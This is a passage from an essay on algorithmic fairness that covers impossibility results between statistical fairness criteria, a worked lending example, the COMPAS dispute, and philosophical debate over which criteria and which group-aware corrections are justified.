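For the lender this is 0.2 × 0.6, the 12-point gap between 56 and 44 per cent. The gap is zero only if base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR. In the second case, people who would repay are no more likely to get a loan than people who would not. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) proves that both kinds of equality can hold only in these two cases, and calls a model in the second case a random classifier.

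Their example is a bank that preselects mortgage applications from 6,000 experienced workers, a third of whom would repay on time, and 2,000 young workers, a tenth of whom would. The bank could preselect 30 per cent of each group at random, which would equalise the selection, true positive and false positive rates but would not help predict who will repay. It could use a model with a true positive rate of 70 per cent and a false positive rate of 30 per cent in both groups, but this would preselect 43 per cent of the experienced workers and 34 per cent of the young ones. Or it could keep the true positive rate at 70 per cent and preselect 30 per cent of each group, but the false positive rate would then be 10 per cent for experienced workers and about 26 per cent for young ones.

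Auditors often compare selection rates because they have no reliable record of the true outcomes, and the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights recommends this comparison in its framework for risk profiling. But a model with equal selection rates may have unequal error rates, and vice versa. Bargh and colleagues therefore advise auditors to find out, or at least estimate, whether base rates differ before they interpret the result.

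Calibration conflicts with equal selection rates for a simpler reason. A calibrated score averages to the group's base rate, so groups with different base rates must have different average scores. The lender can still approve the same share of each group by using different thresholds, as it did earlier with thresholds of 50 per cent for group A and 30 per cent for group B. Equal selection rates can also coexist with predictive parity if the share of refused applicants who would have repaid differs between the groups. If the lender approved 400 people from each group and 85.7 per cent of those approved in each group repaid, about 43 per cent of the people it refused in group A would have repaid, compared with 10 per cent in group B.

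### Comparing individuals instead of groups

Two other families of criteria do not compare group rates. The first is individual fairness, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012). It requires a system to treat similar people similarly. To apply it, the lender needs a metric, a rule for measuring how far apart any two applicants are for the purpose of this decision. Their chances of getting a loan may then differ by no more than that distance. If two applicants are 0.05 apart, for example, their chances may differ by at most five percentage points. An ordinary threshold often violates this limit, because it approves someone who scores 50 per cent and refuses someone who scores 49. To comply, a lender would have to decide borderline cases partly by lot.

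What individual fairness requires depends on the metric, which, as Kleinberg and colleagues point out, has to come from outside the definition. Suppose the lender measures distance by the difference in applicants' chances of repaying. Individual fairness then allows it to approve fewer people from group B, but rules out thresholds of 50 per cent for group A and 30 per cent for group B, because an applicant with a 40 per cent chance would get a loan only in group B. Someone who believes that past discrimination has depressed group B's chances could propose a different metric, on which a 30 per cent applicant from group B is close to a 50 per cent applicant from group A. That metric would favour the separate thresholds. So people who disagree about which differences between applicants matter will also disagree about which metric to use.

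Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed the second approach, counterfactual fairness, in 2017. A decision is counterfactually fair if the same person would have received it had their protected characteristic been different. To apply this test, the lender needs a causal model, a set of equations describing how the characteristic affects everything else about a person. Suppose that in one of these equations, belonging to group B lowers income by $5,000. The lender takes an applicant from group B who earns $30,000 and works out what the equation implies about their other circumstances. It then keeps those circumstances fixed, changes the group and recalculates the income as $35,000. The lender must make the same decision in both cases, so it cannot use unadjusted income. It could, however, add $5,000 to the income of everyone in group B.

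Counterfactual fairness is stricter than the test for a direct effect in the Berkeley admissions case because it lets the applicant's department change with the applicant's sex instead of holding it fixed. It also faces the difficulty Hu and Kohler-Hausmann raised about treating sex as separable from its effects. Data alone is often not enough to determine which causal model is right, and whether the lender must adjust income depends on the model. If the $5,000 gap came from where people live, and group membership did not influence where they live, the lender could use income unadjusted.

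Smola and Smola exclude both families of criteria from their theorems, so the proofs about group rates do not show that either is impossible to achieve. Neither can be checked, however, until somebody supplies the metric or the causal model.

### How much unfairness there must be

Chouldechova and Kleinberg and colleagues proved that some criterion must fail without giving a single total for the failures. Elzayn and Goldin supply one. Their identity applies to any score that is calibrated for the population as a whole, even if it is miscalibrated within each group. It adds together two kinds of gap:

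- differences in average score between members of the two groups who have the same outcome, which they call imbalance
- differences in how often members of the two groups have the outcome when they have the same score, which they call miscalibration

Each gap gets a weight, which is larger when more people have that outcome or score and when both groups are well represented among them. The weighted total equals

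mean squared error × (group A's share of people with the outcome − group A's share of people without it).

Mean squared error measures inaccuracy as the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, with repayment counted as 1 and default as 0. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget".

In the loan example, group A makes up 60 per cent of the people who would repay and 40 per cent of those who would not, so the term in brackets is 0.2. The identity applies to the lender's four-level score. It also applies to the lender's decisions if we treat approval as a score of 80 per cent and refusal as a score of 20 per cent, the repayment rates among all approved and all refused applicants.

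| | Four-level score | Approve or refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Total unfairness budget | 0.028 | 0.032 |
| Part due to imbalance | 0.028 | 0 |
| Part due to miscalibration | 0 | 0.032 |

The score is calibrated in each group, so its violation of the fairness criteria is all imbalance. The decisions have equal error rates, so their violation is all miscalibration. Among both approved and refused applicants, those from group A repay more often than those from group B. The total violation is slightly larger for the decisions because they carry less information than the score.

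A correction that leaves accuracy unchanged can therefore only exchange one kind of gap for the other. A correction that makes the model less accurate increases the total, and a more accurate model reduces it. Elzayn and Goldin tested this by training four types of model on four standard datasets, including COMPAS, with increasing numbers of inputs. As accuracy rose, the total fell by close to the predicted amount. Ready-made fairness methods that reduced one kind of gap tended to increase the other, and often made the model less accurate.

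Gaps in opposite directions cancel, so a model could have a total of zero and still contain two large gaps, one favouring each group. The link with accuracy also depends on the outcome being yes or no. Suppose the lender instead predicts what fraction of a loan each borrower will repay, and every fraction from 0 to 1 is equally common. Its model can distinguish only between borrowers in the upper and lower halves, so it predicts 0.75 or 0.25. Group A makes up 90 per cent of the upper half and 10 per cent of the lower half, but within each half the two groups repay alike. This model is calibrated in both groups and gives the same prediction to people who repay the same fraction, so it has neither miscalibration nor imbalance, even though it is far from perfect and the groups' average repayments are very different (0.7 and 0.3). Elzayn and Goldin constructed this kind of case to show that the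 impossibility does not automatically carry over to outcomes measured on a scale.

### No finite checklist is enough

Smola and Smola prove that no finite list of criteria can certify fairness, if fairness means that the two groups' data have identical distributions. Under that definition, an auditor can't get around these conflicts by picking a list of compatible criteria and certifying any model that satisfies them.

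Many fairness criteria compare the average of some quantity in two groups. The equal selection rates criterion, for instance, compares the average of a quantity that is 1 for people who get the loan and 0 for everyone else. If two groups pass every criterion on a list but still differ, there is another criterion of this kind that they fail. For example, two groups can have the same average income and the same average debt while one has a much wider spread of incomes. Groups that differ in some further way could also pass a check on the spread. The proof represents the difference between the groups' data as an arrow in a space with infinitely many dimensions, and each criterion as a direction in that space. The groups pass a criterion if the arrow is at right angles to its direction. If the groups differ, the arrow has nonzero length, so its own direction is a criterion they fail. Unlike the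 earlier theorems, this one applies even when base rates are equal.

The definition of fairness is very demanding. A lender whose applicants in group A are on average a year older would fail it, and the extra criterion the theorem guarantees may be one nobody has reason to care about. Smola and Smola acknowledge that a finite list is enough if only a limited family of criteria matters. The problem also looks smaller in their own experiments on the COMPAS data, where satisfying the two most informative criteria left a difference between the groups that was too small to measure.

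An infinite list of checks can certify more. For example, checking selection rates at every possible threshold establishes that a score has the same distribution in both groups. Smola and Smola show that such lists run into the older conflicts. When base rates differ, a score with the same distribution in both groups, both overall and among people with the same outcome, contains no information about the outcome. Likewise, inputs cleaned so thoroughly that every model built on them is fair in both senses contain no information about the outcome.

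### How close a model can come

Exact equality is rarely necessary, and the proofs leave more room for approximate equality than the word "impossibility" suggests. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect, but "nearly" can include a wide range of values. According to Elzayn and Goldin, a 2023 empirical study by Bell and colleagues found that tolerating small violations can make it feasible to satisfy several criteria at once, especially with better models.

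Chouldechova's identity shows how tolerating a difference in PPV helps. When the lender required exactly equal PPV, group B's false positive rate had to fall to 8.9 per cent. If the lender lets group B's PPV be five points lower than group A's, the rate can be 12.8 per cent, and a difference of 13 points allows the full 20 per cent.

Smola and Smola give a lower limit for the conflict between selection rates and error rates. The gap in selection rates plus the larger of the gaps in TPR and FPR must be at least the gap in base rates times the difference between TPR and FPR in either group. The lender's sum of 12 points is exactly at this limit. If its groups' base rates had differed by two points instead of 20, the minimum for an equally informative model would have been 1.2 points. A gap that small would often pass the kind of test that Ferrara proposes.

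COMPAS was far from the limit. The groups' base rates differed by 12 points and its TPR exceeded its FPR by at most 29, so the minimum sum was about 3.5 points. The actual sum was 45 points, with 24 in selection rates and 21 in false positive rates. Most of that was avoidable, but with drawbacks. If the county had relabelled a random one in seven of the higher-risk Black defendants as low risk, and a random one in five of the low-risk white defendants as higher risk, both error rates would have been about 38 per cent in both groups, and the gap in selection rates would have shrunk to three points. But among defendants then rated higher risk, 63 per cent of the Black defendants and only 51 per cent of the white defendants would have reoffended, and over 300 people in each group would have had their rating changed at random. More carefully chosen cut-offs for each group could do better, but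 they would still be a group-aware correction.

### What a proof cannot decide

ProPublica and Northpointe could both accept every theorem above without changing their minds. If fairness requires only that a score mean the same thing for everyone, COMPAS came close to being fair, and its unequal error rates are a side effect. But COMPAS was unfair if people who would not reoffend must face the same risk of being rated dangerous, and equal predictive value would not make it fair. The proofs rule out meeting both requirements, but they don't show which one matters more, or that fairness consists in either. Kleinberg and colleagues expressly decline to recommend a criterion, and Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". Smola and Smola's suggestion that courts might give priority to equal error rates and employers to equal selection rates is a moral opinion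 that does not follow from their theorems.

A proof also takes the outcome label as given, whether or not it is accurate. ProPublica and Northpointe both relied on arrest records, because nobody has a record of every crime. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police solved 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes, so some people counted as "did not reoffend" must have reoffended without being caught. If police catch offenders from one group more often, the true base rates may be closer together or further apart than 51 and 39 per cent, and the disputed error rates may also be wrong.

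## Moral arguments about which criteria fairness requires

ProPublica and Northpointe could both appeal to the principle that fairness means treating like cases alike, so, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the principle cannot settle their dispute. It favours calibration if two defendants are alike when they are equally likely to reoffend, since they should then get the same score. It favours equal error rates if they are alike when they go on to behave in the same way, since they should then be equally likely to get a high score. Philosophers have instead invented simpler cases, in which it seems obvious whether anyone is treated unfairly, and checked which criteria those cases satisfy.

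### People, coins and rooms

Much of the debate concerns a case from Hedden's *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). Everyone in a population is randomly given a weighted coin and randomly assigned to one of two rooms. Each coin is correctly labelled with its chance of landing heads. To predict whose coin will land heads, a predictor uses the number on each person's coin as their score and predicts heads if the score is above 50 per cent. It ignores the rooms, and no other method could be expected to do as well.

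In Room A, 12 people have coins labelled with a 75 per cent chance of heads and eight have coins labelled 12.5 per cent. In Room B, ten people have coins labelled 60 per cent and ten have coins labelled 40 per cent. If the coins land heads exactly as often as labelled, ten of the 20 people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal.

| Measure | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people who get heads | 68.75% | 52% |
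| Average score of people who get tails | 31.25% | 48% |
| Share predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| False positive rate ÷ false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| Share of heads predictions that are right | 75% | 60% |
| Share of tails predictions that are right | 87.5% | 60% |
| Share of all predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |
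| Predicted heads ÷ actual heads | 1.2 | 1 |

The predictor violates ten of the eleven statistical criteria Hedden considers. It satisfies only calibration within groups, because each score is the coin's true chance. The gaps between the rooms arise because room A has clearer cases, not because of unequal base rates, which cause the conflict in the impossibility theorems. Anyone who knows only the labels will be wrong more often about a 60 per cent coin than about a 12.5 per cent one.

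Hedden asks whether the predictor is unfair to individuals because of the group they belong to. This differs from unfairness to a group as a whole, and from unfairness to an individual for an unrelated reason, such as poor eye contact in an interview. Since the predictor seems perfectly fair in this sense, Hedden concludes that none of the ten criteria is necessary for fairness, but that calibration may be.

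Violating one of the ten criteria can still be evidence that something else is wrong. Dividing these 40 people at random would produce exactly this split about once in 138 billion attempts, so anyone who found gaps this large between real groups would have good reason to look for a cause.

### Whether rooms are like races

Hedden concedes that rooms are very different from races. Nobody has been oppressed for being in room A, and people's rooms don't affect their coins, whereas race influences many of the features that a model uses. In a second, somewhat more realistic version of the case, a calibrated model predicts loan default from people's real features, some of which they may have acquired through injustice, and the people are then assigned to rooms at random. Depending on who is in which room, the model can violate the same ten criteria without being unfair to anybody because of their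 room.

In *People are not coins*, Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) object that predictions about coins and people rest on different kinds of data. We can estimate a coin's chance of landing heads by tossing that coin many times, but a court can't repeatedly release the same defendant to see what happens, so it has to rely on what other people did. They argue that relying on other people's behavior infringes a person's right to be treated as an individual, though other considerations can outweigh that right. They also argue that such predictions may have to meet extra conditions to be fair.

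Their analogy is the claim that a whale must be blue to be healthy. A healthy red whale refutes it, but if there are two kinds of whale, the other kind might still need to be blue to be healthy. The logic is sound, but it shows only that equal error rates might be necessary for predictions based on other people. It also has less force against Hedden's second version, since a model of loan default would normally learn from other borrowers, though that version still doesn't include a group with a history.

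### Whether a score can mean the same for everyone

Hedden argues for calibration on the grounds that without it, the same score would be evidence of different risks in different groups, which seems to amount to treating people differently because of their group. Elzayn and Goldin add that a miscalibrated score gives officials who care about the outcome an incentive to consider group membership.

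In *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, Hu (2024) replies that calibration cannot guarantee that a score means the same thing for everyone, because each person belongs to many groups. In Hu's example, a model gives a score of 8, meaning an 80 per cent risk, to people in eight groups of equal size. The table gives the share of each group that has the outcome.

| People who score 8 | Men | Women |
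|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

The score is calibrated by race and by age, because the average is 80 per cent for Black people, white people, 35-year-olds and 20-year-olds. It is not calibrated by sex, since the average is 92.5 per cent for men and 67.5 per cent for women. Emily is a white woman aged 20. Her risk is 80 per cent if we think of her as white, 67.5 per cent if we think of her as a woman, and 70 per cent if we use all three traits. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among these figures the reference class problem. A model could avoid this problem by being calibrated in every possible group, but only a perfect predictor can do that, because we could define a group made up of the people any other model gets wrong.

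A defender of calibration might settle for the claim that once an official knows a person's score, knowing their race does not help predict the outcome. This is true in Hu's example if the official knows only the person's score and race. If the official also knows the person's sex, race does help predict the outcome. Among women who score 8, 70 per cent of Black women and 65 per cent of white women have the outcome.

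A defender of calibration could also say that it is fair to groups rather than to individuals. Hu considers this "cold comfort" to the people being scored, who have to live with their own scores, not their group's average. Hu's criticism leaves room for other justifications, such as using calibration to find problems. Lippert-Rasmussen goes further in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*. People do not think that a lack of calibration makes ordinary hiring unfairly biased, and Lippert-Rasmussen finds it hard to see why algorithms should be different.

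### Matching the base rates

The philosopher Benjamin Eva has proposed a weaker criterion called base rate tracking, which requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates (Eva 2024, *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*). Any calibrated score meets this requirement, including the lender's four-level score and the scores in Hedden's case. *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues 2024) proves that the criterion is strictly weaker than calibration but still conflicts with equal error rates except in trivial cases.

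Eva uses a case about drivers, which Hu examines, to argue that calibration is too strict a criterion of fairness. Old drivers have a 2.5 per cent risk of an accident if they have good credit and a 5 per cent risk if they have bad credit. Young drivers have a 3.75 per cent risk whatever their credit. An algorithm scores everyone with good credit at 5 per cent and everyone with bad credit at 10 per cent. It is miscalibrated by age, because old drivers are safer than young drivers with the same score if that score is 5 per cent, and more dangerous if it is 10 per cent. If the four groups are the same size, these differences cancel out, and Eva judges the algorithm fair to both ages.

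Hu doubts it. An old driver with good credit gets no benefit from the algorithm's leniency towards old drivers with bad credit. The algorithm also separates young drivers by a trait that has no connection with their risk. Base rate tracking has the same weakness, because it depends only on averages. A lender could shuffle the scores at random among the members of each group and still satisfy it. But Eva claims only that base rate tracking is necessary for fairness, not that it is enough.

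The idea behind base rate tracking is that differences in treatment should match differences in risk. Eva thinks it would be manifestly unfair to predict that women awaiting trial will reoffend about as often as men if women reoffend much less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers airport screening as a counterexample. Everyone's bags are scanned, although some passengers pose a greater risk, and many people would think it less fair to single out the riskier ones. The example shows that unequal risks do not always call for unequal treatment, but it concerns what the airport does, while Eva's criterion applies to scores. An airport could estimate each passenger's risk accurately and still scan every bag.

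### Errors and their costs

Hellman (2020) similarly distinguishes belief from action in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*. Predictive parity helps us decide what to believe about someone with a given score, but fairness usually concerns how we act. Some philosophers, however, think that a belief can itself wrong someone. Hedden alludes to a 1995 incident in which a woman asked the Black historian John Hope Franklin to fetch her coat while he was hosting a dinner at a club. Her assumption would arguably have wronged him even if she had kept it to herself and statistics about the club's staff had made it a reasonable guess.

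Hellman recommends looking at the ratio of false positives to false negatives. Choosing a threshold for bail involves deciding how many people it is worth jailing needlessly to stop one who would reoffend, and it would be unfair to set different numbers for Black and white defendants. In ProPublica's data, COMPAS produced about three false positives for every two false negatives among Black defendants, and about three for every four among white defendants. It looks as if the tool was set to tolerate more needless jailing of Black people.

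A difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives is only a sign of unfairness, because the ratio also depends on base rates. The lender's error rates are equal across the groups, but it makes two false positives for every three false negatives in group A and three for every two in group B. The ratio can differ even when base rates are equal. Hedden's predictor makes three false positives and one false negative in room A, and four of each in room B. Hellman therefore treats a difference as a reason to suspect that the data are biased or that the tool is compounding an earlier injustice. Hellman thinks the most promising remedy is to make the tool more accurate overall.

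Babic and Johnson King reach a similar position with a different argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argue that fairness requires a decision-maker to care equally about each group, and they treat unequal error ratios as evidence of unequal care unless there is another explanation. There is another explanation in the coin case, because the predictor uses the same cut-off for everyone and one room has more borderline coins. The county that used COMPAS would have to show that its error ratios had a similar explanation.

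Robert Long rejects equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. In a passage that Hu quotes, Long grants that misclassified people can complain about the mistake, but denies that a higher false positive rate shows they faced a higher risk of misclassification because of their group. Long thinks fairness requires giving equal weight to the risks and harms of error for each group. This can lead to different thresholds, because the same error may harm some people more than others. If jailing someone needlessly is as bad as releasing someone who reoffends, a court should jail people whose risk of reoffending is above 50 per cent. If needless jailing does twice as much harm to members of a poorer group, perhaps because more of them lose their jobs, the threshold for that group should be about 67 per cent.

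The harm an error does also depends on what the score is used for. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the legal scholar Sandra Mayson argues that even a false positive from COMPAS could benefit a defendant if high scores led to helpful services. If the county had used COMPAS to offer job training, the people with a complaint would have been those who reoffended after being rated low risk and denied help. COMPAS rated 48 per cent of white reoffenders low risk, compared with 28 per cent of Black ones. The scores and outcomes would be the same, but the unfairness would fall more heavily on white defendants, so we can't tell from error rates alone whom a tool treats unfairly.

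### Background injustice

Hedden's rooms example shows that unequal accuracy is not necessarily unfair, but Lazar and Stone offer a reason it might be unfair in our circumstances. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argue that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group than for an advantaged one, and could be improved without making predictions for the advantaged group unreasonably worse. Using such a model reinforces the injustice that helped produce the gap in accuracy.

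Hedden's predictor passes Lazar and Stone's test, because neither room is disadvantaged and nobody could improve the predictions. In ProPublica's data, COMPAS's ratings were right for 64 per cent of Black defendants and 67 per cent of white defendants. COMPAS might fail the test, depending on whether the company could have closed this gap and how much that would have harmed white defendants. The lender's decisions are right for 80 per cent of each group, so neither group has a complaint under the test.

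The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a different problem, which David Gray Grant identifies and calls "evidentiary unfairness". Disadvantaged people often have fewer of the features that predict good outcomes. Someone in a poor neighbourhood who would repay a loan may have no way to prove that they would. In the loan example, the scores are perfectly calibrated, but 75 per cent of the people in group A who would repay have a score of 90 per cent, compared with 56 per cent of those in group B.

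The coin case also limits this argument. People in room B who get heads have lower scores than their counterparts in room A, but they have no grievance. If group B's good borrowers have a grievance, it must depend on why the evidence in their favour is weaker.

Fabian Beigang proposes testing whether predictive parity and equal error rates hold among matched people, who belong to different groups but are otherwise similar. Suppose that applicants with the same score are alike in everything relevant to repayment. The lender could then match 490 people from each group, including 250 pairs who score 90 per cent. The matched groups would have equal base rates, and every measure in the loan example would be the same for both.

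Matching removes the conflict by setting aside the differences that concern Grant. It treats a low score as part of an applicant's relevant circumstances, even if past discrimination caused it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, matching also assumes that we can separate race from everything correlated with it. Critics such as Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny that we can.

Hedden can accept that group B has suffered an injustice and still deny that the algorithm is unfair, because the unfairness could lie in society or in what people do with the predictions. Hedden compares algorithms to a congestion charge, which reduces traffic but takes a larger share of poor drivers' income. The best response may be to keep the charge and cut taxes for low earners. If no such remedy is available, Hedden accepts that there can be good reason to modify or abandon even a fair algorithm.

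### Complaints that compare no groups

Even a model that treats every group alike can be open to other complaints, such as that it is inaccurate or arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a lender whose records happen to include several people named Jamila who defaulted. The lender's model learns to reject applicants named Jamila, although the name has nothing to do with repaying loans. Creel and Hellman think this arbitrariness is not a moral problem in itself if the name is also unrelated to race or any similar trait. In their view, it becomes one if every lender uses the same model, or trains its own on the same data, because people named Jamila then cannot borrow from anyone.

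Suppose ten lenders each wrongly refuse one in five of the people who would repay. If their mistakes are independent, all ten will refuse about one good borrower in 10 million, but if they share a model, all ten will refuse one in five. None of the group measures can detect this difference, because the error rates can be equal in both groups either way.

Another complaint is about being judged by what other people did, and it applies far beyond courts and banks. In an example from Viganò and colleagues, the only practical way to estimate a 50-year-old's chance of dying of cancer within ten years is to observe what happens to many other 50-year-olds. If there is a right not to be judged this way, we must often be justified in overriding it.

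Philosophers disagree about what would resolve the complaint. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that some want decision-makers to use more detailed statistics, but Emily's 70 per cent is still a fact about a group. Benjamin Eidelson would allow generalisations even about race and sex, as long as the decision-maker also considers how a person's own choices set them apart. Frederick Schauer thinks equality sometimes requires us to ignore individual differences altogether, as in airport screening.

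Another view is that a decision is unfair when it is not the one a person deserves. Zhang, Ying and Miao (2026), in *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness*, measure unfairness as the probability that the actual decision differs from the deserved one. Nobody can observe what people deserve, so their method relies on assumptions. One is that what an applicant deserves does not depend on their group once we know their other relevant characteristics. Another is that unfair decisions never favour the disadvantaged group or harm the advantaged one.

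Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the first assumption is not enough to define desert, since a coin flip would satisfy it. Somebody still has to choose the relevant characteristics. Their loan example counts annual income as relevant, and an applicant whose income is low because of past discrimination could reasonably object to that choice.

### What constructed cases can establish

A single fair case that violates a criterion refutes the claim that fairness always requires that criterion. Anyone who accepts Hedden's verdict on the coins but still wants courts to have equal error rates therefore needs a reason that applies to courts and not to coins. A constructed case is much less useful for showing that a criterion is sufficient for fairness. Smola and Smola proved that no finite list of criteria is sufficient, at least if fairness means that the groups' data match completely.

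Hu warns that constructed cases can mislead us even about which criteria are necessary for fairness. The people in them usually have only one or two traits, which hides the reference class problem. Whoever writes a case also decides which facts we see. The algorithm in Eva's example may seem fair because credit appears to be the only information it had. A real insurer has much more data, and we would expect it to find something that predicts accidents among the young.

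Hu also points out that philosophers use "fairness" to mean different things. Hedden asks whether individuals are treated unfairly because of their group, Eva whether groups are treated fairly, and Long whether procedures are fair. Two people may disagree about Eva's case only because one is thinking of the old driver with good credit and the other of old drivers in general.

Finally, a criterion could matter to fairness without being strictly necessary for it. For Elzayn and Goldin, miscalibration and unequal scores for people with the same outcome are both matters of degree, and larger gaps are generally worse. In reply to a similar suggestion, Hedden argues that the coin predictor is perfectly fair, so breaking the ten criteria does not make it even slightly unfair. But someone can agree with that and still think the 21-point gap in COMPAS's false positive rates counts heavily against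 COMPAS, because of what a false positive does to a defendant and why the gap exists.

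## Moral arguments about which corrections are justified

If the lender accepts that a gap in its decisions is a bias, it still has to decide what it may do about the gap, and almost every correction leaves somebody worse off. Its options, roughly from least to most disputed, are to collect better data, predict a better label, drop an input, choose the least discriminatory of several equally accurate models, use group membership in training, set a different threshold for each group, reserve a fixed share of loans for each group, or stop using the system.

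### Corrections that ignore group membership

Better data mainly help people whom the system has misjudged. The lender refuses 80 people in group B who would repay, and a record of their rent payments might identify some of them. Better data hurt people who looked more creditworthy in the old data than they are, but these people have little ground for complaint. Collecting the data also hurts anyone who would rather keep their rent payments private.

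But better data may not close the gap. With perfect foresight, the lender would approve 600 people from group A and 400 from group B, widening the gap from 12 percentage points to 20. A stricter lender that approves only applicants with scores of 90 per cent has a gap of 25 points, which perfect foresight would narrow. Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, expects prediction errors to widen gaps in general, because the best candidates from disadvantaged groups tend to look less promising in advance.

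A better label can take benefits from people who had no good claim to them. If the American health-care algorithm had predicted patients' illness rather than their costs, some heavy users of health care would have lost extra help that was meant for the sick. Other labels are harder to agree on. Narayanan (2025) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that algorithms for allocating donated organs have put maximising benefit above other values, such as what patients deserve, with little public debate.

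Dropping an input helps the people it counted against and harms those it favoured, who can complain that a lender is ignoring true information about them. It may also achieve nothing. In the Copenhagen Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness' *Abstracts* (2020), Tom Douglas and Ben Davies point out that a crime-prediction model with no information about race could still learn a perfect proxy for it. On some accounts of why discrimination is wrong, using that model would be as bad as explicit racial profiling. In *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), Mayson considers dropping such inputs superficial at best, because the underlying problem is that all prediction is based on the past.

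Choosing among equally accurate models seems to have no downside. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) lists better ways of finding such models as one of the main needs of discrimination investigators. Some applicants whom the old model would have approved will be rejected, but nobody is entitled to one model over another that is just as good.

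The lender may have a better complaint, because equally accurate models are not always equally profitable. Its current model makes 200 mistakes about group B, wrongly refusing 80 people and wrongly approving 120. A model that wrongly refused 55 and wrongly approved 145 would be just as accurate and would approve 490 people instead of 440. But if a bad loan costs six times what a good one earns, the 50 extra loans, half of them bad, would lose the lender as much as 125 good loans earn.

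### Corrections that use group membership

The lender could use group membership while training the model, then apply the same model to everyone without asking which group they belong to. This can help people in group B whose strengths the old model undervalued. An applicant from group A who loses out can object that the lender chose the model with group results in mind, even though the lender never looked at that applicant's own group. Chien and colleagues report that scholars disagree about whether such a system is disparate treatment.

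Separate thresholds give rejected applicants a stronger complaint. With thresholds of 50 per cent for group A and 30 per cent for group B, the lender approves 120 people from group B who score 30 per cent, and refuses 380 people from group A with the same score. Of those 380, 114 would have repaid, and they can say that only their group kept them from a loan. But Eidelson cites a 2018 article in which Jon Kleinberg and others argue that a decision-maker who cares about the make-up of the selected group should leave the predictions alone and change the thresholds. Separate thresholds may therefore be the least wasteful correction, even though they sort people by group most openly.

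Fixed shares can force a lender to refuse some applicants in order to lend to others. Suppose the lender can afford only the 1,000 loans it makes now and reserves half for each group. It would have to refuse 60 people from group A who score 50 per cent, 30 of whom would repay, to lend to 60 people from group B who score 30 per cent, 18 of whom would repay. A refused applicant could point to someone with a lower score who got the loan instead. The lender would also have to keep to the shares even if next year's applicants were very different.

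### Anti-classification and anti-subordination

Much of the disagreement about group-aware corrections comes from two principles, which Chien and colleagues take from the legal scholars Jack Balkin and Reva Siegel. Under anti-classification, treating people differently because of a protected characteristic is discriminatory, whatever the aim. Under anti-subordination, the law should work to undo hierarchies between groups, even if this means taking protected characteristics into account.

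The best argument for anti-classification is that the refused applicant from group A may have had no part in any injustice and is as likely to repay as the person from group B who got the loan. Under a flat ban, nobody has to trust officials to decide which groups deserve help. Eidelson, who rejects anti-classification, quotes the Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia's denial that there can be "either a creditor or a debtor race". Special treatment can also stigmatise the people it is meant to help. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2022) describes this as one side of the legal scholar Martha Minow's "dilemma of difference", the other being that treating everyone alike preserves the effects of past wrongs.

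The hardest case for anti-classification is one in which sorting people by race harms nobody. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, imagine a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white ones. The hospital could treat more Black patients whose risk is uncertain as high risk. Some would have unnecessary scans, but doctors would catch more cancers, and white patients would lose nothing if there were enough scanners. Anti-classification rules this out. Its defenders could make an exception for harmless corrections, but they would then be accepting that the aim of a racial classification matters to whether it is justified.

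Eidelson makes a strong case for anti-subordination, based on the idea that inequality does more damage when it follows a visible trait such as race. Employers use the trait to guess at people's skills, and people who expect rejection have less reason to acquire those skills, which makes the guess more accurate. Segregated neighbourhoods and social networks spread each person's setback to others. Stigma makes outsiders less sympathetic, as in the different American responses to crack in Black communities and opioids in white ones. These effects don't depend on errors or on how the pattern began, so even an employer who could predict performance perfectly would help sustain it. Eidelson adds that ordinary bans on considering race or sex also help break the pattern, so the two principles often support the same policy.

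They conflict over corrections like separate thresholds, which also raise difficulties for anti-subordination. Eidelson imagines a bank that relaxes its mortgage criteria to reach more Black borrowers, many of whom default and end up worse off than if they hadn't borrowed. Eidelson accepts that the stricter criteria might then be better, despite the larger gap. The lender has good reason to worry about this, because 84 of the 120 extra people approved at the lower threshold would default.

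The mortgage case shows that the principle depends on a correction's actual effects, and its supporters can accept that. They have more difficulty answering a poor applicant from group A who is refused despite having the same score as a successful applicant from group B. Eidelson concedes that anti-discrimination rules leave out some people who are just as badly off as those the rules help, because including them would not change the pattern. That explains the policy, but it gives the refused applicant little reason to think it fair.

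### Levelling down

Chien and colleagues describe a rule of thumb in American employment law that treats a selection rate below 80 per cent of another group's as a possible sign of disparate impact. Group B's selection rate is 78.6 per cent of group A's. The lender could raise this ratio to 80 per cent by approving eight more applicants in group B or ten fewer in group A. The table gives average results, assuming the lender changes the decisions closest to its threshold.

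| | Eight more approvals in B | Ten fewer approvals in A |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the people affected | 30% | 50% |
| Of whom would repay | 2.4 | 5 |
| Change in the number of mistakes | 3.2 more | none |
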